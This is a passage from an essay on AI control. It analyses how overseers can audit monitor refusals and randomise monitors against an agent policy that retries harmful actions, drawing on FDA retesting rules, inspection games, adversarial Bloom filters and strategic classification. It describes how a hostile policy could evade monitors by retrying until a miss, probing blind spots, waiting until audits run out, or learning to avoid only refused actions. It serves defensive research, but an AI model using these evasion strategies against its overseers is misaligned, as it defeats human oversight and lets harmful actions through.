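The policy is in a race between a miss and an audit, and the refusals that nobody audits only delay the result. If the overseer audits every refusal, P equals q, so unlimited tries are no better for the policy than one. The table shows the chance of success for a miss rate of 2 percent, including cases where the overseer also caps the number of tries:

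| Share of refusals audited | At most 10 tries | At most 100 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 17.5% | 63.9% | 67.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

When the audit rate a is much larger than the miss rate q, the total risk P is roughly q/a, so halving the miss rate helps about as much as doubling the audits. With a miss rate of 0.1 percent, auditing a tenth of refusals keeps the total risk at 1 percent even with no cap on retries. Audits also limit how much the policy can learn, because they shorten the run. With a miss rate of 2 percent and a tenth of refusals audited, the run lasts only 8.5 tries on average.

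The formula assumes that the miss rate is the same on every try, that the policy can't predict which refusals the overseer will audit, and that ending the run stops every copy of the agent working on the same task. Private search leaves no refusals to audit, so the overseer also has to audit some passed actions.

Auditors also make mistakes. If an auditor recognises a random 80 percent of bad actions, the effective audit rate is 0.8a. With a monitor miss rate of 2 percent, the policy's chance of success rises from 2 to 2.5 percent when the overseer audits every refusal, and from 17 to 20 percent when the overseer audits a tenth of them. Consistent mistakes are much worse. If the auditor always clears a certain kind of bad action, audits never stop a policy that keeps attempting it, and its chance of success over unlimited tries is 100 percent.

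Slow audits can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the overseer audits every refusal, but the policy can make ten more tries before the first audit finishes. It then gets 11 tries, and its chance of success is 20 percent instead of 2 percent. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on inspections under formal agreements, calls the longest acceptable delay before detection the "critical time". For a refused action, the critical time ends when the policy makes its next try. The overseer can pause the agent until the audit finishes, but honest agents then have to wait after every false alarm.

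False alarms are likely to be the most common difficulty. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them bad, and the monitor misses 2 percent of bad actions and refuses 2 percent of acceptable ones. It refuses 98 bad actions and about 20,000 acceptable ones. A team that can audit 200 refusals a day covers 1 percent of them and finds about one bad attempt. A policy that keeps trying then has a 67 percent chance of getting a bad action through before an audit catches it. If the false alarm rate were 0.2 percent, the same team could audit nearly 10 percent of refusals, and the policy's chance of success would fall to about 18 percent. Reducing false alarms therefore improves security as well as convenience, as long as it doesn't raise the miss rate.

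The team could also audit refusals from the agents with the highest CUSUM scores first, rather than choosing them all at random. This would find repeated attempts more efficiently, but the team should keep some random audits to catch agents that rarely attempt harm.

### How drug makers must treat a failed test

Drug manufacturers must follow rules about retrying. They test samples from each batch, and a result outside the required range ("out of specification") corresponds to a monitor's refusal. A company can't sell a batch that fails, so it has an incentive to test again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls it "testing into compliance" when a company repeats a test until the batch passes and then disregards the failures without scientific justification.

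In the leading court case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey set out in 1993 when a manufacturer may retest after a failure. The analyst and a supervisor must first review the procedure, the calculations and the instrument. If they find a laboratory error, a retest replaces the original result. If they find no cause, the company must retest more extensively to decide whether the failure was a fluke. If the fault lies in the manufacturing, further tests can't make the batch acceptable, because testing alone "cannot infuse the product with quality".

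The court also required a company to decide in advance when testing stops, and to reject the batch if the results are unsatisfactory at that point. The rules for taking a new sample from the batch are stricter. The company can do this only if the official testing standards permit it or there is evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative.

When an investigation found no cause for a failed test, Barr had two more analysts test the same sample. It released the batch if both new results and the average of all three were within the required range. The court rejected this rule, reasoning that the amount of retesting should depend on the history of the product and the batch. A government inspector testified that five passes out of six would not be enough to overcome a failure, but seven out of eight might be.

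The difference matters most for a borderline batch. Suppose a batch has a 50 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If the company can retest until it gets a pass, it will almost certainly release the batch. Under Barr's rule, ignoring the condition about the average, the company releases it 62.5 percent of the time, with 50 percent from passing the first test and 12.5 percent from failing once and then passing twice. Requiring seven passes after a failure lowers the total to 50.4 percent. A strict rule can therefore remove nearly all the risk that retries add, but the batch still has a 50 percent chance of passing the first test.

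The court also rejected the government's position that a batch fails after any out-of-specification result the company can't explain. It called this extreme because one bad result among a million tablets would be enough to fail the batch. FDA's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), leaves similar room for judgement. In one example, a batch must have between 90 and 110 percent of the stated strength. The first result is 89.5 percent, a full investigation finds no cause, and seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1 percent. The company might reasonably release that batch. If the first result is 89 percent and two retests give 90 and 91 percent, the average of 90 is acceptable, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak.

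The guidance explains legally binding regulations but isn't binding itself. It advises companies to set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and to give every result to the people who decide on the batch. An overseer could likewise show a human reviewer all of an agent's refused attempts along with the action that finally passed.

Federal regulations also require the company to investigate a batch it has already rejected, because the same fault may affect other batches. Many monitoring systems could use such a rule. Refusing a bad action prevents the immediate harm, but whatever caused the agent to propose it may also be present in other sessions. An overseer who investigates only the actions that get through will miss most of the evidence of that cause.

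When a drug batch is retested, every test examines the same batch, so seven passes are good evidence that the first result was a mistake. But an agent's next seven actions are different from the one the monitor refused, so their passes are little evidence about that action. The drug rules apply most directly when an overseer has the monitor read the same action again.

A history in BioPharm International, a trade publication, condemns testing into compliance but argues that the court and the FDA turned a minor quality control problem into a major one. A later consent order required Barr to report every out-of-specification result for its reintroduced products to the FDA for two years, according to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*. The ruling and the guidance establish what companies must do, but they don't show how many bad batches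 the rules have kept off the market.

### Can the prospect of an audit deter a policy?

So far, audits have only stopped policies that had already decided to try, but a policy that expects an audit might not try at all. Game theorists have studied this kind of decision since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications such as insurance and environmental protection. By the usual definition, which *Timely inspection and deterrence* adopts, inspections deter a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less from it than from behaving legally.

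Let G be what the policy gains from a successful bad action, and L what it loses if an audit ends the run, both compared with behaving honestly. Each try brings G with probability q and costs L with probability (1 − q)a. Audits therefore deter the policy if

a > qG / ((1 − q)L)

If the miss rate is 2 percent and the gain G equals the loss L, auditing just over 2 percent of refusals is enough to deter the policy. If the gain is ten times the loss, the overseer has to audit about 20 percent, and if it is more than 49 times the loss, even auditing every refusal won't deter the policy. An unaudited refusal leaves the policy in the same position, so it makes the same decision on every try. In this model, it either never starts or continues until it succeeds or an audit stops it.

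A real overseer has a limited number of audits, and a policy that can count them might wait until they run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this problem. Its simplest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspected party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. Suppose the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability p. Violating in the first period then brings an average gain of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting, and violating in the second period only if the inspection has already happened, brings an average gain of p. The inspector does best when these gains are equal, at p = 1/3, and the inspected party's expected gain is then 1/3.

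Larger penalties considerably reduce the violator's expected gain. With ten periods, three inspections and one planned violation, von Stengel's general formula gives an expected gain of 48 percent of the reward when the penalty equals the reward, and 3.3 percent when the penalty is ten times the reward.

The inspector can do even better by committing to a random schedule in advance. In a version of the game where a detected violation harms both sides, the inspected party then complies while any inspections remain, but has no reason to comply after the last one. An overseer could therefore announce how often audits happen but keep the remaining number secret, so that the policy cannot adjust its behavior when they run out.

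It is much less clear whether deterrence applies to AI systems. These games assume that the inspected party has stable aims, knows roughly how likely an inspection is and acts on what it expects to gain or lose. A company that could lose its licence fits this description fairly well, but an agent that makes a careless mistake doesn't. It isn't weighing the harm against a penalty, so an audit can find the mistake but can't deter it. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on these games, points out that most inspected parties behave legally in practice and that both sides benefit from avoiding false alarms. Honest agents and their overseers should benefit in the same way.

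Whether audits deter a hostile policy depends on what it would lose if caught. If it has aims that extend beyond the current session, it could lose a lot from an audit that leads its developer to retrain or withdraw it. If it cares only about the current task, or expects its developer to replace it soon anyway, it has little to lose, and the audit rate needed to deter it may be impossibly high. An overseer can't directly measure what the policy would gain or lose, and can't be sure that it believes what it is told about audits.

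Developers can also train a policy to avoid the actions that audits expose. This changes the policy's tendencies as well as its incentives. The policy may learn to stop proposing harmful actions, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds that the monitor refuses. In the second case, there would be fewer refusals to audit, but the policy would be no safer.

The audit formula doesn't depend on deterrence, because it assumes that the policy always tries and never gives up. An overseer can use it to choose an audit rate and treat any deterrence as an added benefit.

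## When does randomising the monitor help?

Random audits work because the policy can't predict which refusals a person will examine. An overseer can also make the monitor unpredictable by choosing at random which of several monitors checks an action. How much this helps depends on when the overseer makes the choice.

Suppose bad actions come in five kinds, and the overseer has five monitors. Each monitor passes every bad action of one kind and refuses those of the other four, and no two monitors have the same blind spot. If the overseer always uses the same monitor and the policy knows its blind spot, the first bad action passes for certain. A random choice lowers that to 20 percent, but the policy may get more than one try. This table gives the chance that at least one bad action passes within five tries:

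| How the overseer picks the monitor | Same action repeated | One kind of action, reworded each time | Five different kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random choice on every try | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| One random choice, kept for the whole task | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Choice computed from a secret key and the action's exact text | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| All five monitors must pass the action | 0% | 0% | 0% |

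If the overseer makes a new choice on every try, repeating an action works. Each try has a 20 percent chance of success, so the chance of at least one success reaches 89 percent after ten tries (1 − 0.8^10). If the overseer chooses once and keeps the choice, repeating an action gains nothing, but a policy that tries all five kinds is certain to find the gap. Its chance of success after k tries is k/5, which equals the bound for bare refusals when ε is 20 percent. The secret key stops exact repeats from helping, but a reworded action gets a new draw.

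If the policy submits one bad action ten times and carries on after each pass, the monitor misses two on average under either of the first two schemes. With a new choice each time, at least one miss is very likely. With a choice that lasts, there is a 20 percent chance that all ten tries pass and an 80 percent chance that none do. If a single miss could be catastrophic, the lasting choice is therefore better against a policy that can only repeat itself.

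Allowing an action only when all five monitors approve it would catch every bad action in the example, but if each monitor has an independent false alarm rate of 2 percent, the five together refuse 9.6 percent of acceptable actions. Running all five also costs five times as much as running one. Refusing an action only when at least two monitors object would still catch every bad action here, because each kind gets past only one monitor, and the false alarm rate would be about 0.4 percent. Real monitors share many of their mistakes, and neither choosing one at random nor combining them can catch what they all miss. Still, if an operator can afford to run every monitor, combining them well will usually work better than choosing one at random.

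### Randomness inside a single monitor

A single monitor can also be random. A language model that samples its verdict may refuse an action once and pass the same action a minute later. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in image classifiers that add random noise to each image before labelling it. If the classifier draws fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one error on the same image grows with repeated attempts according to the basic law. If it reuses the same noise, its answer to that image never changes, so resubmitting the image can't raise the chance of an error.

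The test used a standard set of small images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. The classifier labelled each image by a majority vote over a varying number of copies. Under repeated tries, the version with fresh noise was less reliable than the version with fixed noise at every number of copies tested, including the 100 that the method's inventors used.

Fixing the noise can make a classifier less accurate under attack when the attacker can study its inner workings. For one defence, which uses an image-generating model to clean each picture, accuracy under attack was 88 percent with fresh noise and 67 percent with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83 percent, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. The 21-point loss from a single pattern is large, although most of the protection survived without randomness, as Lucas and colleagues stress.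 For the other two defences they tested, fixing the noise made almost no difference at ordinary settings.

### Bloom filters and adaptive queries

An exact theory of fresh and lasting randomness exists for a much simpler kind of check, the Bloom filter, which is a compact membership list. It stores a set of items as a string of bits, using several hash functions that each turn an item into a position in the string. To add an item, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1, and to look one up, it checks whether all of those bits are 1. An item on the list always gets a "yes", but an item that isn't on it sometimes does too, because other items have set the same bits.

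Allowing these errors saves a lot of memory. A list of n items with error rate ε needs only about n log₂(1/ε) bits, which is about 6.6 bits per item when the error rate is 1 percent. A mail server could hold a million approved addresses in less than a megabyte. If the server used the filter to let approved senders through, a mistaken "yes" would be a miss, because it would admit spam.

The usual 1 percent figure assumes that nobody chooses an address based on the filter's earlier answers. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, dropped that assumption. In their game, an adversary picks a set of items, and the filter builds its memory using random choices that the adversary can't see. The adversary then asks about up to t items, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers. Finally, it names an item that is not in the set and that it hasn't already asked about,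 and wins if the filter returns "yes". A filter is resilient if no efficient adversary wins with probability above ε.

A small secret key is enough to achieve this almost exactly. Before storing or looking up an item, the filter scrambles it with a keyed pseudorandom permutation, a reversible scrambling that no efficient program without the key can tell from a random one. The error rate rises from ε by at most a negligible amount, however many queries an efficient adversary makes. The only extra memory is the key. Naor and Yogev built a version using AES, a standard cipher, that ran about as fast as ordinary Bloom filters.

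The proof starts with the case where the permutation is truly random. A new item would then land in a random place unrelated to the earlier answers, so its chance of a mistaken "yes" would still be at most ε. An adversary that did noticeably better against the real filter could be used to tell the pseudorandom permutation from a random one, which is supposed to be impossible. The argument holds even if the adversary sees all of the filter's memory except the key.

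Naor and Yogev also proved that some such cryptography is necessary. Most cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they don't, an efficient adversary can defeat every Bloom filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory.

A limited number of answers nearly determines the behaviour of a filter with a small memory. A filter with m bits has at most 2^m possible states. A state that gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction δ of all items would match the filter's answers on t randomly chosen items with probability at most (1 − δ)^t. The chance that any such state matches them all is therefore at most 2^m(1 − δ)^t, which is tiny once t is several times m/δ. After that many answers, any state that fits them is almost certainly a good copy of the real one. Only the difficulty of finding a state that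 fits then protects the filter, and finding one would be easy if one-way functions did not exist.

Naor and Yogev extended the theorem to filters that make new random choices on every query and even change their memory as they go, so fresh randomness does not remove the requirement. Such a filter must still return "yes" for every item on the list, and its memory is too small to record the list exactly. So for almost every list, some other items always get a "yes", whatever random choices the filter makes later. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a monitor, because a monitor is allowed some false alarms. But if a monitor can't distinguish a bad action from an acceptable one, randomness can only make it refuse both more often.

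A filter can avoid the cryptographic assumption if the number of queries is limited. Naor and Yogev constructed one that resists t queries from an adversary with unlimited computing power, using extra memory roughly proportional to t.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A secret key prevents the adversary from learning to do better than chance. But the error rate still applies to each new item separately, so the total risk grows with the number of tries.

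The game also excludes repeats, even though an address that the filter wrongly accepts will keep working once an adversary finds it. Naor and Oved's *Bet-or-Pass* points to separate research by Bender and colleagues on filters that correct each mistake once it is found. An overseer can similarly block any bad action that an audit finds among those the monitor passed.

Naor and Oved found that the original game has a further weakness because it forces the adversary to name an item at the end. They compare it to a surprise exam that a teacher sets for one of the next six days at random. A student can bet once that the exam is the next day, winning $5 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A bet on a random day has an expected profit of zero. But a student who is allowed not to bet can wait, and bet only if the first five days pass without an exam. The chance of that is one in six, and the bet is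 then certain to win, so the expected profit is 5/6 of a dollar.

The exam date resembles a monitor that the overseer picks once and keeps. In the five-monitor example, a policy that has had four different kinds of action refused can try the fifth, which is certain to pass. A policy that can do harmless work in the meantime can wait until an attempt is likely to succeed.

In Naor and Oved's stricter test, the adversary can decline to bet. A correct bet gains 1/ε and a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), so random guessing breaks even. The filter fails if any efficient adversary can expect a noticeable profit. Naor and Oved prove that a modified version of one of Naor and Yogev's designs passes this test. A secret key alone doesn't guarantee that a filter will pass, since Tirmazi (2025) proves in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* that a standard Bloom filter with keyed hash functions fails in all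 practical cases.

### Why a monitor can't scramble its input

The secret key works because a Bloom filter only has to recognise exact items. Scrambling sends two nearly identical addresses to unrelated places, so a mistake on one doesn't help anyone predict a mistake on the other. A monitor has to judge actions it has never seen by their meaning, which it couldn't read if the overseer scrambled them first. When it reads them unscrambled, similar actions tend to get similar verdicts, so one miss suggests where to find others. The overseer can hide which monitor is in use, but each monitor's errors still form a pattern that a policy can learn.

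Learned Bloom filters show how far a secret key can help when part of the check depends on meaning. A learned filter puts a machine-learning model in front of an ordinary Bloom filter to save memory. In the usual design, it accepts every item the model accepts and sends only the rest to the ordinary filter, which serves as a backup. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) points out that securing the backup filter is therefore not enough, because an adversary can exploit the model's mistakes.

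One solution takes the final decision away from the model. The model still reads the raw item, but its output only determines which of two backup filters checks the item. The system accepts the item only if that filter returns "yes". The security comes from the backup filters, each of which scrambles items with its own secret key.

An operator can use this design only where a list can determine whether an action is allowed, such as a list of addresses an agent may email. An operator with enough memory to store that list exactly doesn't need a Bloom filter, because an exact list produces no mistaken acceptances to exploit. There is usually no list to check new code against, so the final decision has to depend on a judgement of what the code does.

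### When a mixture beats the best single classifier

For classifiers that do read their inputs, research supports randomisation under narrower conditions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies decisions such as loan approvals, where applicants can change their details, at a cost, to get a better result. The lender announces a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then makes a fresh draw for each decision. The best mixture is at least as good as the best single classifier, because always using one classifier counts as a mixture.

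Suppose that approval is worth 1 to an applicant, that the lender switches between two classifiers with equal probability, and that fooling both costs too much to be worthwhile. If fooling one costs 0.6, an applicant would do it when the lender is known to use only that classifier, but not for a half chance of approval, which is worth only 0.5. If it costs 0.3, the applicant will still do it but will succeed only half the time. An applicant whom one classifier already accepts may also decide that getting the other to accept them isn't worth the cost. Randomising helps if the people it discourages are mostly people the lender should refuse. This favours pairs of accurate classifiers that applicants would have to fool in different ways.

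Let R(f) and R(g) be the two classifiers' error rates after applicants adapt to each one, R(mix) the error rate of an equal mixture, and R* that of the best single classifier. Geary and Gouk measure the benefit of mixing as

Λ = R(f) + R(g) − 2R(mix)

The mixture beats the best single classifier exactly when Λ is larger than (R(f) − R*) + (R(g) − R*), the total by which f and g fall short of that classifier. On a card-fraud dataset, Λ was 0.332 and the combined shortfall was 0.072. Half the difference is 0.13, so the mixture's error rate was 13 percentage points lower than the best single classifier's.

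The largest gains on two other data sets, about credit and housing, were 8 and 15 points. These figures come from one split of the data and from the level of difficulty of cheating at which mixing helped most. When cheating was very hard or very easy, the mixture had no advantage. Going beyond two classifiers helped little and sometimes did harm.

Geary and Gouk also compared mixtures with a single classifier that the lender keeps secret. At first, the secret classifier did at least as well as the mixture. But when applicants shared their results, they worked out which classifier was in use, even though 5 percent of the reports were wrong. On the card-fraud data, the secret classifier became less accurate than the mixture within 100 reports. The mixture kept its advantage because applicants who know the probabilities still can't be sure which classifier will be used next.

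These results assume that each applicant gets one decision. If an applicant can apply five times without penalty, and each application has an independent 50 percent chance of approval, at least one will succeed 97 percent of the time. An AI agent may be able to retry with almost no effort or penalty, in which case randomising each decision doesn't deter it. The overseer has to penalise failed attempts, for instance through random audits.

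Earlier research on altered images reached conflicting conclusions. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one in its model. In its experiments, a random mixture of classifiers was 55 percent accurate under attack, compared with 42 percent for a standard defence. But *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found existing methods of this type more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed. The 2023 paper also worked out when such mixtures can help and proposed a better way to train them.

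*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) has the most useful result for a monitor. It shows when a random mixture of classifiers beats every classifier in the set it draws from. It also shows that, for decisions with two possible outcomes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as the mixture, though it may lie outside that set. The five monitors follow this pattern. Against a policy that knows all the blind spots, a random draw beats any single monitor on the first try, but a fixed rule that combines the monitors does better still. The operator may not be able to afford that rule, and for other mixtures such a rule may be hard to find.

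The case for randomness is stronger when there are more than two possible outcomes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, conclude that randomness can play a crucial role in that setting. A monitor that only passes or refuses actions has two outcomes, so this stronger case does not apply to it.

### Costs for operators and honest users

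Random verdicts are hard to reproduce. If an auditor resubmits a refused action and it passes, the first refusal could have been a false alarm or a correct verdict from a different monitor. The operator therefore has to record which monitor, threshold and random seed produced each verdict. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that the same input should get the same label every time when a decision is critical. It proves that a classifier can draw its random noise in advance, reuse the same draws for every input and take a majority vote, and still perform nearly as well. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the adversary.

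Testing also takes more work, because the rule of three applies to each monitor separately. Showing that each of five monitors has a miss rate below 1 percent would take about 1,500 tests without a miss, compared with 300 for one monitor. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators to test a defence with its randomness switched off first, then restore the randomness gradually and check that attacks succeed less often. It also warns that a huge number of random settings does not guarantee a similarly large gain in protection, since the same input may fool most of them.

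An operator can randomise the threshold of a single monitor instead of switching between monitors. In the model of *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), the defender's best strategy is to choose at random among threshold classifiers. The operator still needs to measure misses and false alarms at each threshold.

A low average false alarm rate can hide large differences between sessions. Suppose four of five monitors refuse 1 percent of acceptable actions and the fifth refuses 6 percent, for an average of 2 percent. If the operator assigns one monitor to each session, an honest agent that takes 2,000 actions can expect 20 false alarms with one of the first four and 120 with the fifth. If the operator instead picks a monitor at random for each action, every session can expect about 40, but the same harmless command may be allowed once and refused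 later. Setting every monitor to the same false alarm rate reduces the difference between sessions, though one monitor may still refuse some kinds of honest work much more often than another does.

Geary and Gouk acknowledge that randomisation treats identical people differently and will refuse some who deserve approval. They reply that a fixed classifier strict enough to discourage cheating also refuses deserving people, often those least able to adapt their applications. They add that people must be able to trust the draw, which may require audits or a public source of randomness. An overseer who promises random checks needs similar evidence that nobody, including the policy, can predict or influence which monitor comes next.
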